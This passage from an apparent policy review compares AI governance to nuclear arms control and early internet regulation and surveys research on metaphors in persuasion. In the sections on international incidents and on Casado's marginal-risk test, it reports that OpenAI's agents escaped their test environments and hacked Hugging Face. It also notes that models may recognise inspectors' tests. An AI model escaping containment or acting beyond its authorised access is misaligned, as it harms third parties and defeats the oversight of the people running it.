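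The nuclear system is weakest at its last step, responding to violations. The International Atomic Energy Agency found discrepancies in North Korea's accounts of its nuclear material in 1992. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002, then left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had given warning, but other governments could not agree on an effective response. An AI agency would have the same weakness, and governments would have less time to respond if models improved quickly.

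An exact copy of the IAEA would also not require inspections in the United States or China, which lead in frontier AI. Both are among the five countries that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers, and the treaty does not require those five to accept inspections, although all of them allow some voluntarily. An agreement between the United States and China would need to be more like the arms control treaties, in which rivals inspected each other.

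Hatz cites Hickey's study of one such treaty, the 1987 ban on American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. Hickey argues that inspectors need a technical way to distinguish what a treaty bans from what it permits. The banned Soviet SS-20 missile resembled the permitted SS-25, so American inspectors at the gate of a factory in Votkinsk could X-ray containers leaving the factory. AI inspectors have no equivalent tool and must rely on tests that a model may recognise.

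Nuclear technology has many peaceful uses, from electricity to cancer treatment, though critics often object to the comparison because AI is general-purpose and a bomb has one use. The IAEA was designed to oversee a technology with both peaceful and military uses, but its inspectors can rely on physical differences. Most power stations use uranium with 3 to 5 per cent of the isotope U-235, and bombs typically need about 90 per cent. With AI, the same model may help both a chemist and a poisoner. A threshold for the most capable systems would reduce the number of models to inspect, but inspectors would still have to judge uses and safeguards as well as quantities.

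Private companies also lead in AI, while governments built the first bombs. *Silicon Sovereigns* notes that organisations like the UN are often unsuited to direct participation by companies, and often oppose it. The IAEA avoids this problem by making agreements with governments, which then bind their own firms. For example, it inspects reactors owned by private Japanese electricity companies. An AI agency could do the same, but governments would first have to pass laws giving inspectors access. OpenAI's leaders proposed starting with voluntary measures by companies, followed by national rules.

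Finally, AI has caused no disaster comparable to the atomic bombing of Hiroshima in 1945. Several works in Hatz's review contrast the international response to the bombing with the disagreement about AI risk. AI incidents have begun to get governments' attention, though. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a UN scientific panel described in September 2026 how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments that July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That September, 128 of 194 speeches in the General Assembly's main debate mentioned AI, up from five in 2022.

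Nuclear history suggests that an AI disaster might lead governments to negotiate without giving them a reason to agree. The Baruch Plan had failed within seventeen months of Hiroshima. The NPT followed more than two decades later, once both superpowers could destroy each other and, as Boudreaux argues, shared an interest in keeping the bomb from other countries.

### Chips as the uranium of AI

A country can't make a nuclear weapon without enriched uranium or plutonium, so controlling these materials gives some control over the weapons. In a 2024 paper that Hatz reviews, Sastry and colleagues apply the same logic to AI chips. Unlike data and algorithms, chips are physical objects, and only a few firms can make them.

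| | Fissile material | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Enriching uranium or extracting plutonium takes specialised plants | A few firms make them, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the most advanced machines for printing them |
| Detection | It is radioactive and leaves traces that inspectors can find years later | A chip leaves no such traces, but a large cluster uses a great deal of electricity |
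| Signs of forbidden use | Bombs usually need much more highly enriched uranium than power stations | The same chips can train a permitted or a forbidden model |
| Amount that matters | The IAEA uses 25 kg of U-235 in highly enriched uranium as its yardstick, and the physics does not change | The number needed for a given ability falls as training methods improve |
| Copying the result | Every bomb needs its own material | Anyone with a trained model's files can copy them |

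The resemblance is closest for very large training runs. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, can do about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 32,000 chips 90 days. With cooling and other equipment, the chips would draw roughly 45 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes. Power use on that scale would be hard to hide from a determined inspector.

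A training run of 10^25 operations, the threshold Anthropic now recommends, would take only about 3,200 of the same chips and 4.5 megawatts. Many ordinary data centres are larger than that. Better training methods are therefore a bigger problem for a treaty than for a national law, because inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller clusters in countries that might be hiding them. The IAEA's measure avoids this problem because the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not fall each year.

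Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more hopeful. He draws on more than fifty years of nuclear verification and over a dozen agreements that required it. Focusing on AI development that needs very large numbers of chips, he concludes that the problems of verifying an AI treaty could become as manageable as those nuclear inspectors have handled, if governments concentrate on hardware and develop the methods in advance. His argument depends on how long dangerous models will need large clusters.

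Even perfect control of training would not stop people from copying models. A developer may publish a model's files, as DeepSeek did with R1, or a spy may steal them. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so a copy can be useful to people who could never have made the original. Someone who steals a bomb design, by contrast, still needs uranium. Supporters of chip control reply that anyone who wants to run millions of copies still needs many chips. That requirement limits a hostile state's large projects more than it limits a small group that needs one copy to design a pathogen.

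Soviet spies stole information from the Manhattan Project despite its extreme secrecy. Ord, another researcher in Hatz's review, argues that AI developers should therefore not count on secrecy to let them postpone safety work until just before they build powerful AI. He expects rivals to stay close behind even with security like that at Los Alamos.

Under O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, member countries would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits, and together restrict chip sales to countries that stayed out. He modelled it on President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which offered countries help with peaceful nuclear technology and led to the creation of the IAEA. A well-known flaw in this model is that countries can divert the technology to other uses. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for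 peaceful purposes. Chips would be at least as easy to divert, so sharing access to AI through supervised data centres would be safer than shipping the hardware.

### Deterrence between AI projects

During the Cold War each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, which gave both a strong reason not to attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang adapt this idea, mutual assured destruction, to AI and call their version "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM. If one country came close to building an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, covertly at first and perhaps eventually by bombing data centres. Each country would expect this and so would not try to build such an AI.

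Under nuclear deterrence, a government threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas under MAIM it threatens to act before the feared event and so has to know how close its rival is to causing it. An ordinary training run may look much like a decisive one, and a secret advance in methods may be invisible from outside. Sabotage might also fail if the developer had stored copies of the model elsewhere, and bombing a nuclear-armed rival's data centre could start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

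Hendrycks and his co-authors answer some of these objections by suggesting that governments state in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and accept inspections that reduce the risk of a mistaken attack. These suggestions are reasonable, but governments that trusted each other enough to allow inspections could probably also agree on limits, and would then have less need for the threat.

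A closer comparison is the Israeli air raid of June 1981, which destroyed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor, before it could operate. The raid delayed one route to a bomb. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that it also led Iraq to begin a more determined, secret programme, which inspectors uncovered after 1991. Sabotage of an AI project might similarly push the work into smaller and better hidden sites. Because Iraq had no nuclear weapons, the case doesn't show how a nuclear-armed state would react.

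Most researchers in Hatz's review avoid calling AI competition as a whole an arms race, because most uses of AI are not military. Stafford and colleagues instead model a technology race that combines the fears of an arms race with the rewards of winning a patent race. In their model, the danger is especially high when competitors are closely matched, and investing in safety can increase it if that encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

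### What companies and governments said in 2026

OpenAI returned to the idea of an international body several times in 2026, though the proposed powers and members varied. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026) reported in May that the company supported a body led by the United States, with China as a member. In June, according to Gizmodo, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that such an organisation should make it possible to slow frontier development when necessary. A week earlier, Anthropic had said that slowing global development would probably be good if it were possible.

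In July Altman proposed a forum that would set standards and give access to the technology to countries and companies that followed its rules (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). This resembles the Atoms for Peace bargain. It also has the defect Boudreaux sees in the Baruch Plan, because the leading country would write the rules and decide who qualified for access. China has less reason to accept this arrangement than countries without their own frontier developers, and in 2025 it proposed its own world AI organisation.

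The American government rejected this approach. "We totally reject global governance of AI," the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi in February, according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). President Trump rejected it again at the UN in September. The administration has been more open to limited cooperation, and Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reported that officials were talking to allies about joint responses to certain security threats.

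The United States also made a narrow agreement with China on AI incidents, according to the Center on International Cooperation. That agreement has a nuclear precedent that people cite much less often than the IAEA. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of accidents that might set off a nuclear war. They needed no inspectors and little trust, because both wanted to avoid an accidental war. Such agreements seem most likely to succeed while Washington opposes a global regulator, though they would not slow AI down.

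On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for global cooperation and said their companies would slow down if necessary. ABC News pointed out in *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) that both companies had released new models in the week since they first called for a slower pace. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that OpenAI wants common standards on when development should slow or stop.

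Altman spoke more frankly to his staff in October, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), a Chinese article based on reporting by The Information. He described three possible arrangements for superintelligence: an agency like the IAEA, a merger of the main AI laboratories, or one company so far ahead that it could stop the rest. He preferred the agency and opposed the dominant company, but said OpenAI could not give up its competitive position while it waited for others to agree. American and Soviet leaders were in a similar position in 1946, when neither side would give up an advantage before the other was bound by an agreement.

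Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that by the end of November, Altman and Brockman wanted AI laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards before each increase. An agreement among companies could start sooner than a treaty, but it would have no inspectors with legal powers and would not bind a laboratory that refused to join.

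In 2023, UN secretary-general António Guterres backed calls for an AI body modelled on the IAEA or similar organisations, according to ThePrint. In November 2026 he asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Nuclear diplomacy was far slower than that timetable. Eleven years passed between the Baruch Plan and the creation of the IAEA, and another thirteen before the NPT came into force. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy considers an AI counterpart to the IAEA unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026).

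### Whether safety rules ruined nuclear power

In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Marc Andreessen blames the precautionary principle for stopping the spread of civilian nuclear power and calls this perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. If he is right, AI rules could do similar harm.

In 2007 Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated that European coal power caused about 25 deaths from air pollution for every terawatt-hour of electricity, and nuclear power fewer than 0.1, including deaths from accidents. Peter Lang estimated in 2017 that up to 9.5 million fewer people would have died if nuclear power had continued to spread and become cheaper as it did at first. But he assumed that the early trend would have lasted for decades. Manufacturers had sold some of the early American reactors at a fixed price and lost heavily on them, so some of the early prices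 were below what the reactors cost to build.

Construction costs rose steeply in the United States. In 2016, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compiled the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, excluding interest and adjusting for inflation. The cheapest American reactors of the late 1960s cost under $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity. Most of the American reactors still under construction when the Three Mile Island accident happened in March 1979 cost between $3,000 and $6,000 per kilowatt. The regulator tightened its rules after the accident, and builders had to change half-finished plants.

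But costs had roughly tripled before the accident, and utilities had been cancelling orders since the mid-1970s as interest rates rose and electricity demand grew more slowly than expected. Safety rules were already multiplying in those years, so they may explain some of the earlier rise. A 2020 study by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that indirect expenses, such as engineering and supervision, caused most of the increase between 1976 and 1987. Changing rules probably caused some of these expenses, and poor management caused others. The cost of the containment building, which keeps radiation in after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of the increase.

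In South Korea, which built similar reactors repeatedly, Lovering and her co-authors found that costs fell by about half between the early 1970s and 2008. Jonathan Koomey and two colleagues objected that nobody had independently checked the Korean figures. Korean investigators also found in 2012 that suppliers had forged quality certificates for thousands of reactor parts, so weak enforcement may have contributed to the savings. Even so, the contrast with the United States suggests that a country can require safety reviews without costs as high as America's if it keeps its designs and rules stable.

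The delays and cost overruns of the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia are also hard to blame on regulation alone. The reactors opened about seven years late and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate, even though the regulator had approved the design before full construction began. Builders started before the detailed engineering was complete, factory-made sections arrived with faults, and the main contractor went bankrupt in 2017. Safety rules probably made American nuclear power substantially more expensive, but the evidence doesn't support blaming them for most of its decline.

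Delay also costs a reactor builder more than it usually would an AI developer. A company that has borrowed $10 billion at 8 per cent pays about $800 million in interest for each year its plant stands idle, and it may have to tear out concrete if the rules change. An AI developer can still sell its previous model during a review, but a review that took years would be ruinous because models become outdated in months.

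Supporters of AI rules can draw the opposite conclusion from the same history. Accidents badly damaged political support for nuclear power, even where they killed few people. Fourteen months after the Fukushima accident of March 2011, Japan had no reactors running. A frontier AI accident on that scale might lead governments to impose much harsher rules than any they are considering now, so careful developers have a commercial interest in restraining careless ones.

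The most useful warning for people drafting AI laws is the radiation protection principle that exposure should be "as low as reasonably achievable". Critics of nuclear regulation argue that this gives regulators no stopping point, because making a reactor cheaper frees money for further precautions, which then seem reasonable. An AI law that required developers to reduce risk as far as possible could have the same effect. Wasil and colleagues, in another work Hatz reviews, also borrow from nuclear regulation, but they propose that developers show particular risks are below limits set in advance. Such limits would still be strict, and developers would know when they had done enough, as long as someone could measure the risk.

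## The early internet and social media

Opponents of strict AI rules cite nuclear power as an industry that regulation ruined, and the American internet as one that flourished because the government left it alone. The internet is their most common example in arguing for light-touch regulation. Supporters of AI rules point to what the same industry became in the 2010s and conclude that governments waited too long to deal with social media.

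### What American internet policy exempted

The policy had several parts, and each freed online companies from some burdens but not others. The oldest part began in 1966, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephones and broadcasting, opened an inquiry into computers that communicated over telephone lines. This was three years before researchers linked the first computers of what became the internet. Telephone companies were "common carriers", which had to serve every customer at regulated rates. In 1971 the FCC decided not to impose these duties on data processing, because it saw nothing to stop competitors from entering the market. Oxman (1999) adds in *The FCC and the Unregulation of the Internet* that the FCC later spared data services the charges that long-distance companies paid to use local networks.

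But the FCC kept regulating the telephone lines themselves. Phone companies had to let customers plug in their own equipment, including modems, and call any internet provider they liked.

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 as part of a large telecommunications law. It bars treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a libel on a forum, the victim can sue the user but generally not the forum. The forum can also remove posts it finds objectionable without losing this protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) lists the exceptions, which include federal crimes, copyright and other intellectual property and, since an amendment that took effect in 2018, some sex trafficking claims. A company gets no protection for content it helped to create. Much of the rest of the 1996 law imposed heavier regulation, including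 detailed rules that made local telephone companies share their networks with competitors.

In July 1997 the White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which said that the private sector should lead and that governments should avoid new taxes and unnecessary rules. The framework was guidance, not a statute, and President Clinton directed federal agencies to follow its principles (*Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents*, 1997). It still gave governments a role in preventing fraud, protecting intellectual property and ensuring competition, and it warned that they might have to step in if industry did not protect children's privacy. Congress did so the next year with the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act.

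The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred state and local governments for three years from introducing taxes on internet access, taxing the same online sale twice, or taxing online sales more heavily than similar sales in shops. They could still charge their ordinary sales taxes on a book ordered online. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act*, 13 states that already taxed internet access could continue to do so, and Congress extended the ban eight times before making it permanent in 2016.

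### The investors' case

Some of the most prominent people who apply this history to AI work for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. In *Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst*, Casado (2024), a partner at the firm, argues that new rules should address only "marginal risk", the danger that AI adds to those of existing computer systems. He cites the early internet as a precedent, where worms (programs that spread from one computer to another) were a new kind of threat and justified a new approach to security. In other areas, he says, governments did well to extend policies they had developed over decades.

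The test is sensible, but it doesn't always favour light rules. Casado wrote in December 2024 that the discussion of AI's marginal risks still rested on research questions and hypotheticals. Since then, OpenAI's agents have escaped their test environments and hacked another company, a threat at least as new as the worms were. By that test, some new security rules now look justified. The test is also subject to Collingridge's dilemma, because proof of a new risk may come only after the technology has become hard to change.

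Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, made a broader case on the firm's podcast in July 2026. He argues in *AI Doesn't Need New Rules Yet* (Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026) that governments are rushing to regulate AI before they understand it, and that existing laws may already cover many of the risks. The claim about existing laws is plausible for fraud, which is illegal whatever tools the fraudster uses. It is less plausible for the loss of control over a model, which legislators did not have in mind when they wrote those laws.

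### The attempt to pause state AI laws

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to President Trump's tax and spending bill. The ban would have been a form of federal preemption, in which national law overrides state law. Representative Jay Obernolte and members of the House task force on AI wrote the provision, according to Privacy Daily (2025). At the committee session, Obernolte cited Congress's constitutional power over commerce between states, and the committee's chairman said the country needed a single standard.

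Ted Cruz, the Texas senator who led the effort in the Senate, appealed to the 1998 moratorium. At a hearing on 8 May, transcribed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), he urged Congress to learn from "the dawn of the internet". He praised the 1996 telecommunications law and "a 10-year Internet tax moratorium" that had kept state laws from stifling online commerce. The original moratorium lasted three years, so his mistake made it look closer than it was to the ten-year pause on state AI laws that the House proposed days after the hearing.

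Lobby groups drew the same comparison. Americans for Tax Reform said Congress should override state AI rules "like they did internet taxes", and Digital Liberty's *Senator Cruz Leads on AI* likened an AI moratorium to the 1998 Act. The Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act and Federal Preemption* (2021) confirms that Congress wanted to prevent a patchwork of unpredictable and burdensome state taxes, so the two measures shared a purpose.

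The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 and the proposed pause on state AI laws differed greatly in scope. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, objected that the 1998 Act dealt with one well-defined activity, taxation, and had an end date. Courts have also read the Act narrowly. An Illinois court, for example, let Chicago charge its 9 per cent amusement tax on streamed films and music. The AI pause would have covered laws on many subjects, including safety and consumer protection. The precedent supports a short pause on a few specified kinds of law, with Congress required to review the pause before renewing it.

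Under Cruz's version, only states that complied with the pause could draw on a $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, the Texas Tribune (2025) reported. According to Axios (2025), some Republicans objected because they valued their own states' AI laws and feared for popular internet grants. One of them, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, negotiated a weaker version with Cruz, but it pleased few critics. It spared only state laws that did not put a "disproportionate burden" on AI, and ARI thought that many child safety laws would fail this test, according to statements in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. In a committee release, Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, called the amendment "Section 230 on steroids."

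Blackburn abandoned the compromise and moved to delete the pause. The Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025, as Reuters reported in *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025). MeriTalk notes that Cruz voted with her and that Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep the pause. The margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption, since Cruz had not changed his mind. He later said the proposal was "not at all dead", according to MLex's *State AI law moratorium proposal ‘not at all dead’*.

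Supporters then tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill and failed. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to act against state AI laws that "threaten to stymie innovation" (quoted in Kraus, 2026, *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*). The order set up a group in the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but a president can't repeal a state law. In December 2026 Congress still had not passed a general override of state AI laws, and its three main AI proposals would leave stronger state laws in place.

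Andreessen Horowitz supported the pause and now argues, in *Who Regulates AI?*, that states should regulate harmful uses of AI while Congress regulates how companies build models. The firm's guest, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, compares this to cars. He says California may set its own speed limits, but national chaos would follow if it redesigned every engine. California's history weakens his comparison, because the state set its own emission standards for new cars for decades. Those standards changed how engines worked, and other states could adopt them. Carmakers complained about the cost but kept selling cars across the country.

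### Whether light rules produced American leadership

Cruz said in Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz* that American leadership of the internet was the "direct result" of light regulation. Others repeat this account without testing it. Kulothungan, Mohan and Gupta (2025), for example, write in *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* that many people regard the open, decentralised approach as a major factor in the internet's growth. That is true, but it only describes opinion.

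The legal scholar Anupam Chander made a more careful argument in *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014). He pointed out that American law protected internet companies from lawsuits over their users' posts and copyright breaches, while companies in Europe and Asia faced greater legal risks. A service like YouTube would have been a much riskier investment if every user's video could have led to a lawsuit. Some evidence suggests that investors respond to legal protection. In 2008 an American court ruled that a cable company did not itself infringe copyright by storing programmes that its customers chose to record. The economist Josh Lerner estimated that the ruling led to between $728 million and $1.3 billion of extra investment in American cloud computing over the next two and a half years, compared with Europe.

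The timing fits less well, since Amazon, Yahoo and Netscape all started in 1994, and eBay in 1995, before Section 230 existed. The United States already led the world in computers, chips and software. Kraus points out that most of the major European technology laws came long after American companies had become dominant, so those laws can't explain how the companies got ahead. He concedes that the European privacy directive of 2002 may have discouraged investment in online advertising.

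Europe's early internet policy was also lighter than Cruz suggests in the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, where he describes it as heavy-handed and based on prior approval. The European Union's Electronic Commerce Directive of 2000 forbade member countries to require prior authorisation for online services. It also protected a company that hosted illegal material as long as it did not know about the material and removed it promptly once it did. This protection was weaker than Section 230's. American policy was not uniformly relaxed either, since the Justice Department sued Microsoft in 1998 for abusing its monopoly.

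Several other advantages probably mattered at least as much:

- **Capital.** In 1979 the Labor Department made it easier for pension funds to invest in risky companies. New money for American venture funds rose from $424 million in 1978 to more than $4 billion in 1986. In 2024 a report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, put the EU's share of the money raised by venture funds worldwide at 5 per cent, against 52 per cent for the United States.
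- **Market size.** An American company could reach the whole country in one language and under mostly similar laws. A European company that wanted to grow had to deal with many languages and, as Kraus notes, a different set of rules in each country.
- **Public research.** The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation paid for the early internet. Marc Andreessen, who co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, helped write Mosaic, the browser that made the web popular, at a research centre that the foundation funded.
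- **Telephone regulation.** Most American homes paid a flat rate for local calls, so they could stay online for hours at no extra charge. In much of Europe callers paid by the minute.

Affordable internet access over phone lines depended on regulation, which complicates the claim that the internet succeeded because of a light-touch approach. Oxman reports that phone service cost households about $20 a month on average, and unlimited internet access less than $20 more. Hundreds of companies could sell that access because the phone companies had to connect customers' calls to them. Cannon (2003), in *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission’s Computer Inquiries*, concludes that the FCC did not invent the internet but certainly contributed to its success. The FCC gave the new services freedom but firmly controlled the network they ran on. A similar policy for AI might leave applications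 alone but regulate the few companies whose models they all rely on.

But mandatory sharing did not always work. In AEI's 2025 post, Howell says that such rules damaged broadband investment in Europe, and that the United States escaped the same damage only because unregulated cable companies already competed with the phone companies.

Cruz also told the hearing that the American and European economies were virtually identical in size in 1993 and that America's is now more than 50 per cent larger. The figures are roughly right in dollars, but they depend heavily on exchange rates. In 2008, twelve years after the telecommunications law, the countries of today's EU together had a larger economy than the United States in dollars, about $16 trillion against less than $15 trillion, because the euro was strong. Cruz attributed nearly all of the current gap to technology and to shale oil and gas,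 so even by his account technology explains only part of it.

China is another problem for his argument. Its government censored the internet and licensed online services, yet the country produced Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The government also blocked many of their American competitors, so this does not prove that strict rules help. But a large market and plenty of capital were evidently enough to build giant internet companies under heavy state control.

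*The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30* (Jamison, 2026) collects essays by people who studied or applied the law. One contributor, the economist John Mayo, explains that the law's effects are hard to isolate because the web and mobile phones spread at the same time. Light rules, especially protection from lawsuits, probably helped American companies that published their users' posts and videos. They explain much less about the rest of the industry, and nobody has shown that America would have lost its lead under somewhat stricter rules.

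### The claim that governments waited too long

Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, drew the opposite lesson in May 2023, at the hearing where Sam Altman proposed licences for AI. "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media," he said, and it now had a duty to act on AI before the threats became real. During the debate over the pause, Blackburn, a Republican, told MeriTalk that Congress could not block state laws until it had passed its own on children's online safety and privacy. Frazier, who opposes many state AI bills, calls the mood among state legislators a "social media hangover".

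Reed Hundt, who chaired the FCC when Congress passed the 1996 law, has similar regrets. He writes in Jamison's collection that policymakers underestimated the long-term effects of Section 230, which he thinks let harmful behaviour spread with too little accountability. He wants a bipartisan commission to oversee AI.

The evidence is stronger for some harms than for others. Kraus cites a 2024 survey in which 56 per cent of American teenagers who used social media said it hurt their sleep, and 5 per cent said it helped. The difference is large, but such surveys record what teenagers believe about the cause. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed data on more than 350,000 adolescents and found that their use of digital technology explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in their well-being.

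Experiments and natural experiments are better at identifying causes. In 2018 Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a random group of American adults to leave Facebook for four weeks, and their well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations. Luca Braghieri and two colleagues used the fact that Facebook reached American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006, and found that its arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the effect of losing a job. These effects are small for the average person, but they could add up across a population, and some users may suffer far more.

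Neither study tested how today's video feeds affect 13-year-olds. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that research had not shown that social media changed adolescents' health across the population, though the committee did find risks for some young people. The evidence therefore justifies some precautions for children, but it does not show that social media caused most of the rise in teenage depression.

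Other harms are better documented. Facebook accepted in 2018 that it had not done enough to stop people from using its service to incite violence in Myanmar, where the army had driven out hundreds of thousands of Rohingya the year before.

Even where the harm is clear, earlier laws might not have prevented it. Congress acted early on children's privacy with a 1998 law that requires a parent's consent before a website collects personal data from a child under 13. Facebook responded by banning younger children, but they lied about their age to join. In a 2011 survey by danah boyd and colleagues, 55 per cent of parents of 12-year-olds said their child had an account, and most of those parents had helped to create it.

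Repealing Section 230 might also have achieved less than Hundt hopes. The Congressional Research Service explains that a company without the protection is liable only if it has broken another law, and that the First Amendment may protect its decisions about what to publish. Much of what worries parents, such as an endless feed of videos about dieting, is legal. The stronger argument for acting early is that legislators could have given researchers access to the companies' data and learned sooner which users were suffering.

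### Why one history supports both conclusions

The two sides mostly agree about what the laws said. They choose different years and measure success differently.

| Speaker | Period | Outcome | Conclusion for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruz | The 1990s, and the size of the economy today | Investment, jobs and exports | Regulate lightly and limit state laws |
| Jamison | The years since 1996 | New services where rules receded, lawsuits where they did not | Do not create an AI regulator |
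| Hundt | The 1990s and their long-term effects | Competition and cheap access, but also online harm | Create an AI commission |
| Blumenthal | The social media era | Harm to children | Act before the threats become real |

Judgments of the internet's record depend heavily on the years chosen. Cruz told the Senate that by 2000 the country had enjoyed five straight years of record gains in productivity and investment. The Nasdaq, the stock index with the most technology companies, peaked in March 2000 and then lost more than three quarters of its value in two and a half years. Hundt lists the failure to anticipate that boom and bust among the mistakes of the period. Critics of social media usually start around 2010, after most of the growth Cruz admires had begun, so their account includes many harms and few of the benefits.

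Both sets of outcomes could have come from Section 230, which made it cheap to start a service that published strangers' posts but also gave its owners less reason to worry about what people posted. Someone who accepts all the evidence would still have to decide how much harm to teenagers the growth was worth, because that can't be determined from history.

Legislators can, however, judge each part of the policy separately. Keeping data services free of telephone rules and special taxes made it cheaper to get online, and few people blame either decision for social media's problems. The dispute is mainly about Section 230, which protects a company from liability only for information that someone else provided. A chatbot generates its own answers, so the section probably does not protect its developer, although courts have barely tested this. Leaving AI to existing law would therefore expose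 developers to lawsuits that the internet companies of the 1990s did not face.

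## Evidence on whether comparisons change opinions and laws

Senators on both sides of the 2025 debate over pausing state AI laws drew lessons from the early internet, and the Senate then voted 99 to 1 to drop the pause. The result doesn't show whether these comparisons changed any votes. A politician may repeat a comparison because it persuaded her, because she hopes it will persuade others, or because everyone else is using it. South Korean newspapers often cite the Red Flag Act, but parliament still passed the AI Basic Act.

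Researchers have tested how comparisons affect ordinary people by giving random groups the same text with different comparisons in it. The evidence about leaders comes mostly from archives and the wording of laws.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

*Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011) describes the best-known experiments, in which people read a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. For half of them, the report called crime a wild beast preying on the city, and for the other half, a virus infecting the city. Both versions had the same crime figures. In the first three experiments, people then wrote down what Addison should do, and coders sorted the answers into enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, and reform, such as better schools or less poverty. In the last two, people chose from a list what they would investigate first.

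| Experiment | People | Where the word appeared | Enforcement after "beast" | Enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 485 students | First sentence, with a matching verb later | 74% | 56% |
| 2 | 253 online | First sentence only | 71% | 54% |
| 3 | 235 online | A separate vocabulary task before the report | 64% | 65% |
| 4 | 178 online | First sentence only | 40% | 22% |
| 5 | 172 online | Last sentence only | 31% | 36% |

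The word made a difference only when it opened the report, and Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that readers used the metaphor to interpret what came after it. Only 3 per cent of the students identified the metaphor as the most influential part of the report, and most pointed to the crime figures instead. The psychologists calculated that the metaphor shifted answers by 18 to 22 points, while Republicans differed from everyone else by only 8. Their 2013 follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, found a similar effect when people chose from a list of policies.

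*When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) reports four experiments that could not reproduce the effect. They added a neutral version, "Crime is a problem", and had 253 participants in the Netherlands, then 259, 252 and 1,026 in the United States. Readers ranked five policies, three of which counted as enforcement, and scored a point for each enforcement policy in their top two. In the fourth and largest experiment, the average score was 1.05 after "beast", 1.09 after "virus" and 1.10 after "problem". This experiment matters most because the first three had less than a 30 per cent chance of detecting a small effect.

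Steen and colleagues found that people favoured enforcement more after reading about crime than before, whichever word they read. In the first American experiment, average support for enforcement rose from 0.75 to 1.15. Part of the rise may have come from a difference in the questions, because people first ranked policies for the country's ten largest cities and then for a city where crime was increasing fast.

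Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people had come to see one of the five policies differently. On a scale from pure reform (0) to pure enforcement (100), Americans rated neighbourhood watch schemes at 59 in the earlier study but 37 in 2014. The two psychologists therefore counted the schemes as reform, and combined data from Steen's largest experiment with a new one of their own. Enforcement then made up 34.0 per cent of answers after "beast" and 29.6 per cent after "virus". There was a good reason to reclassify the schemes, but the result is fragile, because the same data show the opposite effect under the old classification.

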